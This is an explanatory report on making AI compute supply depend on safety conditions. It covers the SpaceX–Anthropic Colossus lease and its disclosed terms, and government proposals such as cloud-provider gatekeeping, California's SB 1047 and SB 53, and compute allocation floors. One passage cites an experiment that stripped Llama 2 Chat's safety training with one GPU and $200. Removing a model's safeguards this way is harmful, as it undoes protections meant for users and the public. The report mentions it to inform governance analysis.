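# Supplying computing power to AI developers on safety conditions, and taking it back after misuse

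## What does it mean to supply compute on safety conditions?

Companies that develop artificial intelligence need a lot of computing power ("compute"), and most of the leading ones rent it. Conditional provision means supplying compute to a developer only while it meets stated conditions, which here concern safety. A supplier might require outside tests of a model before its release, or prompt reports of serious accidents, and might reduce or end the supply if the developer doesn't provide them. Researchers had discussed such arrangements for some years before Elon Musk said in May 2026 that SpaceX would supply compute to AI companies taking the right steps for humanity and could reclaim it if their AI caused harm.

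### What developers rent

The most common AI chip is the graphics processing unit (GPU). Unlike a traditional processor, a GPU performs many calculations at the same time, according to the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *AI Technology Stack Glossary* (2026). Google designs an alternative, the tensor processing unit (TPU), for a narrower range of tasks. A chip is of little use without a host server that has memory and storage. Large AI projects need thousands of chips with fast connections between them, in a data centre with heavy power and cooling equipment.

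Developers use these machines for two main jobs, training and inference. Training produces a model by processing huge quantities of text, images or other data and gradually adjusting a set of numbers, called the model weights, until the model performs well. Inference runs the finished model, for instance to answer a user's question. The weights are a file, and anyone with a copy can run the model on any suitable chips, even after a supplier has taken back its own.

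Some developers, such as Google DeepMind and Meta's AI laboratory, sit inside companies that own data centres. The research organisation Epoch AI reports in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware and rent from firms such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google, Oracle and CoreWeave. SpaceX, which also develops AI, has begun renting out part of its own capacity. OpenAI's compute drew about 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, enough for roughly 1.5 million average American homes. That year the company divided its compute about evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. A supplier of that much compute therefore has leverage over both a developer's next model and its current business.

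### Why compute gives its supplier influence

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the founding paper on this subject. Its nineteen authors compared compute with the other main inputs to AI models, which are data, algorithms and skilled people. They argued that compute is the easiest to govern because it is detectable, excludable and quantifiable, and because its supply chain is very concentrated. Several of them worked at OpenAI, and Heim, Anderljung and colleagues wrote in a summary, *Computing Power and the Governance of AI*, that it was healthy to suspect bias for that reason. Work from 2025 and 2026 mostly keeps the four properties but revises how far each can be relied on.

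Compute is detectable because large AI projects are hard to hide. In 2024 the biggest installations held tens of thousands of chips, drew dozens of megawatts and filled buildings the size of several football fields. But Sastry and colleagues noted that finding a data centre does not reveal which models run inside it. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) describes newer methods that also make detection harder by letting developers spread one training run over distant sites, and conceivably over several cloud companies, none of which would see the whole run. The paper adds that these methods do not reduce the number of chips needed, so the leading developers will still want vast quantities. Distributed training is a bigger problem for a government looking for unknown projects than for a cloud company, which at least knows who its large customers are.

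Conditional provision depends most on compute being excludable. Anyone who wants to use a chip must possess it or get access from whoever does, and the possessor can cut its network connection or, more crudely, its power. Compute is also rivalrous, meaning that capacity in use by one person is unavailable to others at the same time. Data and algorithms are different, because once a research paper is public, anyone can copy it at almost no cost, and deleting the original does not remove the copies.

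Developers increasingly improve results by using more compute at inference, letting a model reason for longer or make many attempts at a problem. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, points out that stolen or openly published weights are worth less if running them well is expensive, because whoever has them still has to pay for the chips. By that reasoning, a developer that loses its compute but keeps its weights loses more than it would have a few years ago, which arguably gives the supplier more leverage.

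Compute is quantifiable because people can count chips, look up their speed and bill customers by the chip-hour. Analysts estimate the world's total using Nvidia's H100 chip as a unit. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a global total above 15 million such units in January, based on financial reports and analysts' estimates. Estimates from outside a company are imprecise. For example, Epoch AI puts Google DeepMind's compute at the end of 2025 between about 1 million and 2.5 million units. Cloud companies have far better figures on their own customers. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, rates their billing records as a monitoring tool that is usable now, but notes that each company's records cover only its own machines. The legal rules that refer to amounts of compute rely instead on figures that developers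 report themselves.

Regulators have used training compute, counted in elementary calculations called floating-point operations, as a rough sign of how capable and therefore how risky a model may be. But this measure leaves out the compute used to run a model, which also affects its performance. Ord's rule of thumb is that each tenfold increase in inference compute is worth about 0.7 of a tenfold increase in training compute. A model trained with 10²⁴ operations and run with 10,000 times the usual inference compute would therefore gain 0.7 × 4 = 2.8 orders of magnitude and perform like a model trained with almost 10²⁷. A rule that starts at 10²⁵ training operations would not cover it. Ord concedes that many techniques of the time reached a plateau beyond which extra inference didn't help. But developers were quickly learning to use larger multiples, and Ord cites OpenAI's o3 model, which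 used 10,000 times as much compute as the company's smallest reasoning model. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) discusses making cloud companies count inference compute too, which would be more intrusive because they would have to learn something about what a customer's compute was for.

The last property is the concentrated supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, makes all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips. Sastry and colleagues also put Nvidia's share of data-centre GPUs above 90%. That figure now oversimplifies who designs AI chips. According to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*, Google holds about a quarter of all the AI compute sold since 2022, and about three quarters of Google's share consists of its own TPUs. Ownership has become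 more concentrated. Epoch AI calculates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the world's AI compute between them at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Ansari expects manufacturing to become less concentrated over time, which would leave governments fewer points at which to intervene.

None of these properties favours safety in particular. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a resource which is easy to meter and deny lends itself to control by states and companies for any purpose. A supplier that can insist on safety tests by threatening to withhold compute can impose other conditions in the same way.

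Conditions on compute also affect only the AI systems that need a lot of it. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins better than human experts, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train, about a hundredth of the figure for a model like GPT-4. Sastry and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat, whose weights were public, with one GPU and $200, which is too little computing for a supplier with large data centres to have noticed. As methods improve, reaching a given level of ability takes less compute, so more systems fall below the scale at which a supplier can impose conditions. So far, the most capable models at any given time have stayed above that scale.

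### Before, during and after supply

A supplier can apply a condition at three moments, illustrated here with an invented developer, Larkfield. Larkfield wants to rent 20,000 chips from a cloud company for three years, train a model on them, and then sell public access to the model.

*Before supply*, the cloud company refuses to connect Larkfield's chips until it has seen a plan for protecting the weights and an outside audit of Larkfield's previous model. Refusing at this stage does little harm, because Larkfield loses time, the cloud company loses a sale, and no user notices. But the new model does not exist yet, so the cloud company has only promises and past conduct to judge by. Sastry and colleagues call such decisions blunt, since they require someone to know in advance which projects will turn out well. A second condition later on would help. In one of their examples, a developer must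 submit audit results for a model before it gets the compute for a large-scale launch.

*During supply*, Larkfield has continuing duties. Suppose it agreed to finish a set of safety tests before offering the model to the public, and to report serious incidents within a few days. The cloud company can check some of this without reading anyone's data. It can see how many chips Larkfield uses, what type they are, when they are used, and how much internet traffic passes through them. Heim and colleagues explain that inference for customers produces constant traffic, whereas training usually draws on data stored on site. If steady public traffic appears in the month reserved for testing, the cloud company has good reason to ask whether Larkfield has launched early. It cannot tell from the amount of traffic whether the model's answers are dangerous or whether Larkfield ran its tests honestly.

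*After a breach*, the supplier can withdraw compute. Suppose criminals use Larkfield's model to break into hospital networks, and Larkfield ignores the reports for weeks. The cloud company now has much stronger evidence than it had before it supplied the compute, but withdrawing compute may stop a training run halfway and cut off a service that innocent customers rely on. Larkfield still has its weights and perhaps a contract with a second provider. Even without a second provider, it could keep a copy of the model running, since a single copy may need only a few dozen chips, while serving a large public takes thousands. Withdrawal by one supplier can therefore reduce how much a model is used, but is unlikely to eliminate the model.

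The three moments depend on one another. A gate does little if nobody checks afterwards, and a continuing duty needs a consequence for breaching it. But a supplier that relies on withdrawal alone will face its hardest decision when withdrawal would harm other people most, and Larkfield also knows this.

### A provider's terms and a legal duty

A contract with its cloud company or a statute could require Larkfield to report incidents. A contract, such as SpaceX's lease to Anthropic, binds only the two parties. Larkfield's cloud company could waive the reporting requirement, renegotiate it or decide that a breach is too minor to act on, and a rival cloud company need not ask for it at all. A statute covers every developer within its scope, and a cloud company cannot excuse a customer from it.

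Existing law ties some duties to compute, but these work differently from supplying compute on conditions. Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. Its developer must then assess and reduce those risks and report serious incidents. In the United States, Executive Order 14110 of 2023 set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) examined both, together with Britain's non-statutory approach, and found that none attaches an obligation to inference. All three use the amount of compute to identify which models deserve attention. A developer that breaks the European rules may face legal consequences, but the threshold itself does not make its supply of chips depend on compliance.

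Sastry and colleagues describe an arrangement that falls between the two, which they call "digital norm enforcement". A regulator would set the conditions and decide whether a developer had violated them, and the cloud company would carry out the restriction, much as hosting firms already shut down the servers of illegal drug markets. They argue against letting the cloud company decide because it earns money from every customer it admits, and so has an incentive to grant too much access. The argument is plausible, but it rests on incentives rather than on any record of how providers have behaved. It also leaves out providers that build competing models, which might be tempted to grant too little access. Sastry and colleagues present the scheme as an idea to explore, and not all of them favour it.

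The customer's protections also depend on whether a public body makes the decision. Sastry and colleagues want any government control over compute to come with safeguards such as judicial review and public reporting. Under a private contract, a customer has the protections it negotiated and those in general contract law.

### Rewards and penalties

A supplier can offer Larkfield extra or cheaper compute for good safety practice, or threaten to reduce or cut off its compute for bad practice. Sastry and colleagues discuss subsidies mainly as a way to steer AI development and cut-offs mainly as a way to enforce rules, though they acknowledge that the two overlap.

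One argument for rewarding safe developers with compute is that a safe system may be more expensive to build than a careless one, a difference some researchers call a "safety tax". Subsidised compute could cover part of it. Public bodies already run schemes that provide compute, such as the National AI Research Resource in the United States, though its purpose is to help researchers who cannot afford commercial prices. Many economists would ask why the subsidy should not be cash, which the recipient can spend as it likes. One answer is that compute is scarce. Sastry and colleagues report that even companies with budgets in the billions had to wait months or years for large orders, and a developer in that position may value a place near the front of the queue more than a discount.

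Scarcity also makes it harder to distinguish a bonus from a punishment. If all the chips are in use, giving Larkfield 5,000 extra for its good record leaves 5,000 fewer for other developers. Once Larkfield has built its business around the extra chips, losing them will feel much like a punishment, whatever it is called in the contract.

Courts and regulators usually deal with harm after the fact, through fines or damages. Sastry and colleagues would reserve compute controls for cases where these are inadequate because the harm is too great for anyone to compensate, such as a catastrophe or a threat to national security. They also warn that an actor facing a cut-off has a strong incentive to evade it by using weaker chips or finding another source of compute.

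How much a supplier can achieve by setting safety conditions or withdrawing compute depends on how much the developer relies on rented machines. OpenAI and Anthropic lease nearly all of theirs, so they have a great deal to gain or lose from their suppliers' conditions. Google DeepMind has much less reason to worry about outside suppliers, because its parent company owns more AI compute than anyone else.

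## What did SpaceX offer Anthropic, and what did it reserve?

In the spring of 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, could not get compute fast enough. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told developers in May that the company had planned to grow tenfold a year, but that revenue and usage had grown at an annual rate of 80-fold in the first quarter, according to Axios' *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*. Paying customers kept running into usage limits. SpaceX had spare chips. It had acquired Musk's AI company, xAI, along with Colossus 1, a data centre in Memphis that xAI had built to train its own Grok models. An analyst at the research firm PitchBook told Axios that Grok never gained enough users to need all that capacity.

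SpaceX and Anthropic announced on May 6 that Anthropic would use all of Colossus 1. Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* put the capacity at more than 220,000 Nvidia chips and more than 300 megawatts, available within the month. That is roughly a sixth of the power that OpenAI's compute drew at the end of 2025. Anthropic meant the chips to serve its subscribers. Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026) reported that the company lifted the five-hour usage caps for most of them the same day. Customers would therefore soon have noticed if Anthropic had lost the chips. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) gives the same number of chips and the same purpose. Neither announcement includes a price, a duration or a safety condition.

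### Musk's two posts

Musk stated the conditions on X after the announcement. Three months after calling Anthropic's AI "misanthropic and evil", he wrote that he had spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff to understand what they do to make Claude good for humanity, and that he was impressed. Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth* quotes him as adding that "no one set off my evil detector". He expected Claude to turn out well as long as the company kept examining itself critically.

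Musk set out something like a policy in two further statements, both recorded in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal* (Willison, 2026). He compared the arrangement to SpaceX launching satellites for its competitors on fair terms, and said SpaceX would provide compute to AI companies "taking the right steps to ensure it is good for humanity". He then wrote that SpaceX would "reserve the right to reclaim the compute" if a customer's AI "engages in actions that harm humanity".

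Musk's condition for supplying compute concerns a company's conduct, while his condition for taking it back concerns harm done by the company's AI. A careful developer could therefore lose its compute if its model did serious damage. On Musk's wording, a developer that abandoned its safety tests the day after signing would not lose its compute until its AI caused harm. Musk defined neither "the right steps" nor "harm humanity". Willison, a software developer, presumed that Musk would decide what counted, and called the arrangement a new form of supply-chain risk for Anthropic.

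It is hard to tell how much the safety judgement mattered to the decision. In the posts that Willison quotes, Musk mentioned meetings but no audit, test result or written standard. He also gave a practical reason for the lease, saying that SpaceXAI had already moved its training to a newer data centre, Colossus 2. SpaceX was about to sell shares to the public, and a large paying customer would help. In *Elon Musk called Anthropic 'evil' 3 months ago* (Roytburg, 2026), an analyst at New Street Research said that Musk would not want billions of dollars' worth of chips sitting idle. Musk might well have refused a company he thought dangerous, but this deal can't show that, because his commercial interest and his stated opinion of Anthropic both favoured it.

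Roytburg, writing in Fortune the day after the announcement, noted that the harm condition was missing from the press release and that it was unclear whether the contract contained it. Her article still discussed the condition under the heading "The kill-switch clause". Outsiders knew very little about the contract at that point. The same analyst estimated that it was worth $3 billion to $4 billion a year to SpaceX, and within two weeks SpaceX disclosed a price about four times as high.

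### The terms the companies disclosed

On May 20, SpaceX published the registration statement that a company must file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) before selling shares to the American public. SpaceX wrote that Anthropic had agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June as capacity grew (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agreements covered machines in Colossus 1 and Colossus 2, and either party could end them on 90 days' notice. The payments would total nearly $45 billion over three years, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month* reports that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed the monthly figure to Business Insider.

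On May 28, Musk described a much shorter deal, writing that SpaceX had not committed to leasing Colossus for years, Reuters reported. He called the agreement a 180-day lease, followed by a mutual 90-day cancellation right, and said SpaceX had asked for the short term. The filing contained no six-month lease. The Next Web's *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease* calculated that the deal could be worth about $45 billion over the full term, but at most $7.5 billion if it ended after six months.

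SpaceX amended the prospectus on June 1. Malik (2026), in *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, quotes the new wording, which allowed either party to give 90 days' notice "after the initial three-month period". The financial newsletter Cape Fear Advisors, in *SpaceX, Adding It Up*, dates the signing to May 3. Three months from then is August 3, and 90 more days lead to November 1, which is 182 days after signing. Musk's "180-day lease" may therefore have been the shortest time the contract could run. Read literally, though, his post put the notice period after the 180 days, which would have made the earliest end late January 2027. The prospectus is more reliable than the post because SpaceX is liable to investors for false statements in it.

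The terms then changed again. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 as it prepared to sell its own shares. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) quotes the filing's account of the relationship and compares it with SpaceX's. Between May and October, the companies had signed and amended several agreements under which Anthropic would spend up to $120.5 billion over terms running into 2029.

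| Date and document | Capacity | Price | Exit for either party |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 6, both announcements | All of Colossus 1, over 220,000 chips | Not given | Not given |
| May 20, SpaceX's first public prospectus | Parts of Colossus 1 and 2 | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | 90 days' notice |
| June 12, SpaceX's final prospectus | About 325,000 chips across both sites | $1.25 billion a month through May 2029 | 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
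| October 26, Anthropic's registration statement | Full delivery expected in December | About $3.1 billion a month at full delivery, up to $120.5 billion in total | 90 days' notice, after periods ending in January and March 2027 |

The $120.5 billion is a maximum, which the parties can reduce or cancel under certain conditions, as IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* (2026) pointed out. The firm commitment is much smaller, because either company can leave the deal in 2027.

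SpaceX has not named Anthropic in its filings since June. In October it reported that "Customer B" had accounted for 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue, or about $5.03 billion. *Anthropic is SpaceX's biggest customer, bringing in a third of revenue* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Bloomberg identified the customer as Anthropic, which had by then overtaken the US government as SpaceX's largest. Cape Fear Advisors considers the identification sound but not certain. The amount fits a contract whose monthly payments were rising from $1.25 billion to $3.1 billion.

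SpaceX's possible powers over this compute are better considered separately: ending the contract on notice, taking capacity back for its own use, and withdrawing it because of harm. Press reports tended to treat them as one, but the evidence is much stronger for some than for others.

### Ending the contract on notice

Both companies have disclosed this right in SEC filings, and either can use it without giving a reason. SpaceX told the SEC in June that either party could use it "without adverse contractual consequences", in a passage quoted by Cape Fear Advisors. SpaceX could therefore end the contract if it concluded that Claude had become dangerous, without having to prove it.

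The notice right lets SpaceX leave a customer, but it is far too slow for an emergency. On Cape Fear Advisors' reading, neither company can give notice under the first agreement until January 2027, or under the second until March. With the 90-day notice period, supply could end in early April at the soonest under the first and at the end of May under the second. If a Claude model had started causing serious damage in November 2026 and SpaceX had used only this right, it would have gone on supplying compute for about five more months under the first agreement and almost seven under the second.

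Anthropic may want to end the agreements before SpaceX does. It amended its registration statement on November 2. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic, Amended*, report that it had used $5.0 billion of compute under short-term commitments in the third quarter. Anthropic said this compute cost significantly more than comparable compute under its multi-year contracts, and that it planned to replace short-term compute as its own dedicated facilities opened. It did not name the supplier. Cape Fear Advisors assume that Anthropic would give up the SpaceX agreements first.

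SpaceX's notice would, however, hurt Anthropic for a while. Anthropic spent $9.86 billion on compute and infrastructure that quarter, so short-term supply made up about half of the total. Much of the replacement capacity arrives after the earliest date SpaceX could leave. The data-centre company TeraWulf, for example, is due to deliver about 400 megawatts from late 2027. Anthropic also has large contracts with Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Andrew Moore, a former head of AI at Google Cloud, told Roytburg that Anthropic would have contingency plans for three, six and twelve months ahead.

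SpaceX would lose something too, though how much is disputable. In its June letter it told the SEC that it could easily move the capacity to other customers, because advanced AI compute was scarce, or use it for its own models. If that is right, ending the contract would cost SpaceX little, and a threat to do so is believable. But by the autumn Anthropic was apparently providing a third of SpaceX's revenue, and a customer paying $3.1 billion a month is harder to replace than one paying $1.25 billion.

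### Taking capacity back for SpaceX's own use

SpaceX competes with Anthropic. In the May prospectus, it wrote that it was training its Grok 5 model at Colossus 2, one of the two sites it was renting out. It also warned investors that it needed far more AI chips than it could get. It might therefore want the machines back for reasons unrelated to Claude's behaviour.

Musk wrote on May 28, "If compute gets super tight I said we might need it back", and promised Anthropic "a reasonable off-ramp" if that happened. He repeated the point on June 1 and added that a renewal might come at a lower, equal or higher price. His "I said" suggests that he had raised the matter with Anthropic during the negotiations. Anthropic did not immediately respond to Reuters' request for comment.

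SpaceX's possible need for the compute probably does not give it a separate right to take it back. On June 1 Musk gave that need as his reason for wanting a short deal, which makes it a motive for using the ordinary notice right. None of the filed passages that Cape Fear Advisors quotes lets SpaceX recall some of the chips early or shorten the notice period when compute is scarce. In July Cape Fear Advisors concluded that SpaceX would owe 90 days' notice whether it explained such a step as an internal need or as a better offer from another customer. Musk did not say what a reasonable off-ramp would consist of, but it could be those same 90 days.

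The later amendments made this kind of recall harder. SpaceX could have had the machines back by early November 2026 under the June terms, but the October terms make it wait until April 2027 for any of them. SpaceX had asked for flexibility in May, and within months it traded part of it for a much larger contract. This suggests that by then it valued the revenue more than early access to the chips, or that it expected to build enough capacity for both.

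A recall for SpaceX's own use gives Anthropic no reason to act more safely, because Anthropic could lose the compute even if Claude passed every test. Musk promised an off-ramp only for this kind of recall. In his post about harm, he did not promise notice or help with moving elsewhere, and a supplier that believed a model was hurting people would presumably not want to wait.

### Withdrawing compute because of harm

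The public evidence for this right is Musk's post. The condition does not appear in either company's announcement. Cape Fear Advisors quotes passages on the agreements from SpaceX's prospectus, its later quarterly reports and its letter to the SEC, and from Anthropic's registration statement. Those passages cover capacity, fees, length and exit. None of them contains a safety requirement, an acceptable-use rule (a list of things the customer may not do with the machines) or a power to suspend service.

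The contracts would settle the question, but SpaceX did not file them. On May 29 the SEC's staff asked what consideration it had given to filing them. American rules let a company not file contracts made in the ordinary course of business unless the business is "substantially dependent" on them. SpaceX replied on June 1 that it was not substantially dependent on Anthropic, because it could easily redeploy the capacity and because either party could end the contracts on 90 days' notice. That termination right is the best-documented of SpaceX's powers over Anthropic's compute.

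Cape Fear Advisors were not persuaded, because the contract was worth about $15 billion a year and SpaceX's entire 2025 revenue was $18.7 billion. They argued that a business depends on a contract of that size whatever label it uses. The newsletter discloses that it uses Claude in its research, but this argument is based only on SpaceX's own figures. The argument has since grown stronger, as the customer's share of revenue rose from 19.5% in the second quarter to 34.5% in the third.

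The missing harm clause may still exist, since a filed summary can leave out a great deal. Cloud contracts commonly include acceptable-use rules that let the supplier suspend a customer for, say, attacking other computers or breaking the law. These agreements may well include such rules too, and neither company would necessarily mention them to investors. A clause that let SpaceX stop supply whenever it judged that Claude had harmed humanity is less likely to have been left out, because it would put tens of billions of dollars of SpaceX's revenue and a large part of Anthropic's capacity at SpaceX's discretion. Investors in both companies would want to know about it, and Anthropic could hardly describe the months before January 2027 as "non-cancelable" without mentioning the exception.

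In a separate June contract, Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for about 110,000 chips. SpaceX disclosed that Google could terminate or take fewer chips if SpaceX missed a September 30 delivery deadline, so it was willing to tell investors about a specific event that could end a large contract early. In the passages about Anthropic, it did not disclose that harm could end that contract early. This is moderate evidence against a broad harm clause, but little evidence about a narrow one.

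In his post, Musk may also have meant that SpaceX would use its ordinary notice right, which requires no reason, if Claude did harm. Or he may have been stating a general policy for AI customers, to be written into future contracts. This reading fits his wording quite well, since the sentence refers to "AI companies" and does not name Anthropic. He could not add a term to Anthropic's agreement by posting it, because the companies had signed on May 3 and a contract normally changes only when both sides agree.

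Anthropic has described the capacity, confirmed the monthly price, and set out the exit dates in its registration statement. None of these statements, as published or quoted, mentions the harm condition. Anthropic has little to gain from arguing publicly with its supplier about a hypothetical case.

The wording may also matter less than it would with another supplier. Gene Munster of the investment firm Deepwater Asset Management gave the deal an 80% chance of surviving two years, and told Roytburg that the remaining risk had less to do with the provision than with "who's running the provision". Musk had gone from calling Anthropic evil to renting it a data centre in three months. SpaceX also controls the buildings, so it could switch the machines off even without a contractual right to do so. Anthropic could then sue, but its customers would probably notice Claude slowing down long before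 a court awarded damages.

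## How could governments make compute depend on safety?

SpaceX interprets its own conditions and can waive them for a customer it wants to keep. A government could write conditions down, apply them to every developer and let courts review its decisions. Proposals range from modest duties on people who use publicly funded computers to agreements that would deny chips to whole countries. American law contains parts of these proposals, but under the newest federal rule on compute, in force since November 2026, access does not depend on a developer's safety record.

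### Duties attached to public compute

A government has the most freedom to set conditions on computers it pays for. In 2023 an expert panel advised the British government to build an AI Research Resource, a national pool of compute to help universities keep up with industry. Whittlestone, Avin and colleagues, in *Response to the UK’s Future of Compute Review*, welcomed the plan but objected that the panel's review gave the risks of large-scale AI one short paragraph and no recommendations. They proposed tiered access, in which anyone who wanted larger amounts of compute would have to demonstrate responsible use or let outsiders examine the resulting system.

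The response gives no figures, but under one possible scheme, a university group asking for 50 chips would face no extra conditions, and one asking for 500 would submit a written assessment of what could go wrong. If Larkfield, the invented developer from earlier, asked for 2,000 chips, it would have to let outside testers examine its model before release. The operator would hand over the chips in stages, so that Larkfield couldn't collect all of them and then cancel the tests. A government could probably do all this through the terms of the grant, without a new law, because nobody has a right to a public grant.

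The developers who cause most concern don't need government grants of computing power. Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer opened in 2025 with 5,448 Nvidia chips, about a fortieth of the number at Colossus 1. A company that can rent all of Colossus 1 has little reason to accept outside review in exchange for time on Isambard-AI. Burdensome grant conditions would fall mostly on university groups and small companies, whose models are the least likely to be dangerous.

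Whittlestone and colleagues did not expect public compute to be enough on its own. They also wanted companies to report very large training runs wherever these took place, and perhaps later to need a licence for them, and they wanted commercial providers to check who their biggest customers were. Alongside these measures, tiered access would be useful mainly because officials could practise running outside reviews on projects they already supervise. Finally, they suggested giving academics access to companies' finished models, so that some could study leading systems without a large grant.

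There is no clear example of a public programme adopting such tiers since. Public programmes generally assess whether a project is eligible and scientifically worthwhile. The panels that already review these applications could attach safety duties to the largest awards.

### Cloud companies as gatekeepers

Rules for the leading developers have to cover compute that is sold commercially. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes making compute providers intermediaries between regulators and developers. Providers would help protect models from theft, keep records of customers' usage, verify who the customers are and roughly what their largest jobs involve, and restrict compute for those that break the rules. Airlines have comparable duties to keep passenger records, check identities and refuse boarding in cases the law specifies. Banks do much the same to prevent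 money laundering.

Suppose a law required a licence to train any model above a certain size, and Larkfield ordered enough chips to do so. The cloud company would find out who owned Larkfield and refuse the order unless Larkfield had a licence. If it did, training would begin and the cloud company would record how much compute Larkfield used. If the total exceeded what the licence allowed, the cloud company would take a step fixed in advance, such as telling the regulator or limiting Larkfield's access. The regulator would then investigate. Heim and colleagues also imagine providers disabling systems already in operation, such as one that spreads like a computer worm.

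The regulator judges safety, while the cloud company checks only paperwork and quantities of compute, as in the "digital norm enforcement" that Sastry and colleagues described. A cloud company can't confirm that a customer ran a particular safety test without seeing the customer's code and data.

The scheme also needs a law for compute providers to enforce. Heim and colleagues built their American case study on Executive Order 14110, which sought to make providers identify foreign customers and report when those customers trained highly capable models. They wanted to extend the record keeping to domestic customers, then add verification and enforcement. When President Trump revoked the order, he removed the duties that providers would have checked.

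Larkfield could try to escape by renting in a country with looser rules. Heim and colleagues concede that their scheme depends on other countries adopting it, and they leave the legal details of an international version to later research. Escape would be harder for the biggest developers, because five American companies own most of the world's AI compute and an American law could bind them all. A developer could probably find 5,000 chips elsewhere but would struggle to find several hundred thousand.

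Heim and colleagues would also apply these duties to firms that supply compute to their own AI teams. In principle, Google would then have to deny Google DeepMind access to its chips if DeepMind lacked the required paperwork. A regulator would need to inspect such firms directly, because they have little reason to report themselves.

### California's two bills

California nearly gave compute providers some of these duties in 2024. That August, its legislature passed Senate Bill 1047, which covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and over $100 million to train. The bill would have required the operator of a large computing cluster to identify any customer using enough compute to train such a model, ask about the customer's business purpose and assess whether the customer meant to train one. The operator would also have had to keep records that the state's attorney general could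 demand, and be able to promptly shut down all the resources the customer was using to train or run models.

That last duty resembles Musk's idea of reclaiming compute, but it only required operators to have a switch. The bill did not specify when they had to use it. A cloud company could have met the requirement and still kept supplying a customer whose model was doing damage.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He objected that it covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that it might give the public a false sense of security while smaller models did harm. He had a point, since some specialised systems need very little compute. But this supports adding rules for small systems as much as it supports dropping the rules for large ones.

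A year later Newsom signed a narrower successor, Senate Bill 53. It kept the idea that large developers should have a written safety plan and made them publish it. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes the law's two central duties, which New York law also imposes. Developers must publish a framework for evaluating catastrophic risks, along with "system cards" that assess the capabilities and risks of their leading models. SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, as SB 1047 would have done, and requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state. It left out SB 1047's yearly outside audits and all of its duties on cluster operators, including the shutdown switch. If a large developer breaks SB 53, the state can seek a fine, but the law doesn't require the developer's cloud company to find out or to act.

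SB 53 did keep one plan from SB 1047 that could connect compute with safety. It directs a consortium to design CalCompute, a public computing cluster. The consortium could adopt tiers like those in the British proposal, and the conditions would be easier to settle before researchers come to rely on the machines.

### Reserving chips for customers and safety research

A government could leave the supply of chips alone and regulate how developers divide their compute among different uses. In July 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development. About a week later, in August, the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *How to pace the US frontier*, a set of ideas that it calls tentative and says took most of a week. One idea is a pair of allocation floors, which are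 minimum shares of a developer's compute that must go to stated purposes. In the paper's example, at least 70% would serve outside customers, and at least 25% would go to safety research that the company publishes.

That leaves 5% for making models more capable. A developer with 100,000 chips would use 70,000 to serve customers, 25,000 for published safety research, and 5,000 for everything else that goes into its next model, including experiments, training and the AI systems that help with both. If the company had previously used half its chips for research, as OpenAI did in 2025, it would go from 50,000 chips for all research to 5,000 for capabilities research.

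Some safety research also makes models more capable. The project therefore assumes that the safety share advances capabilities as much as another 5% of the developer's compute would. The developer would then progress as if it had 10,000 chips for advancing capabilities.

| Use of 100,000 chips | Even split, no rule | 70% and 25% floors | Same floors, few customers | Temporary pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
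| Outside customers | 50,000 | 70,000 | 30,000 | Up to 100,000 |
| Published safety research | No minimum | 25,000 | About 10,700 | 0 |
| New capabilities | Up to 50,000 | 5,000 | About 2,100 | 0 |
| Idle | 0 | 0 | About 57,100 | Whatever customers don't use |

The floors would restrict a developer with few customers the most. Suppose serving customers takes only 30,000 chips, and idle chips don't count towards the total. Those 30,000 must make up at least 70% of the chips in use, so the developer can run at most about 42,900 and use about 2,100 of them to develop new capabilities. It would have to cut its prices, lease out the remaining chips or leave them idle.

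The rule would slow a fast-growing company less. If a company had a million chips, 5% would be 50,000, as many as the company in the example had for all its research before the rule. A government that wanted to hold back progress for long would have to raise the floors as companies bought more chips. The AI Futures Project proposes adjusting them based on regular measurements of how capable the models have become.

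Auditors with extensive access inside each company would check that the customers were real. Even a real customer could help a developer cheat by using the model to generate training data and selling it back, so that computing power meant for serving customers would support research. The project would therefore forbid developers to buy AI-generated data from outside or to train on their customers' data.

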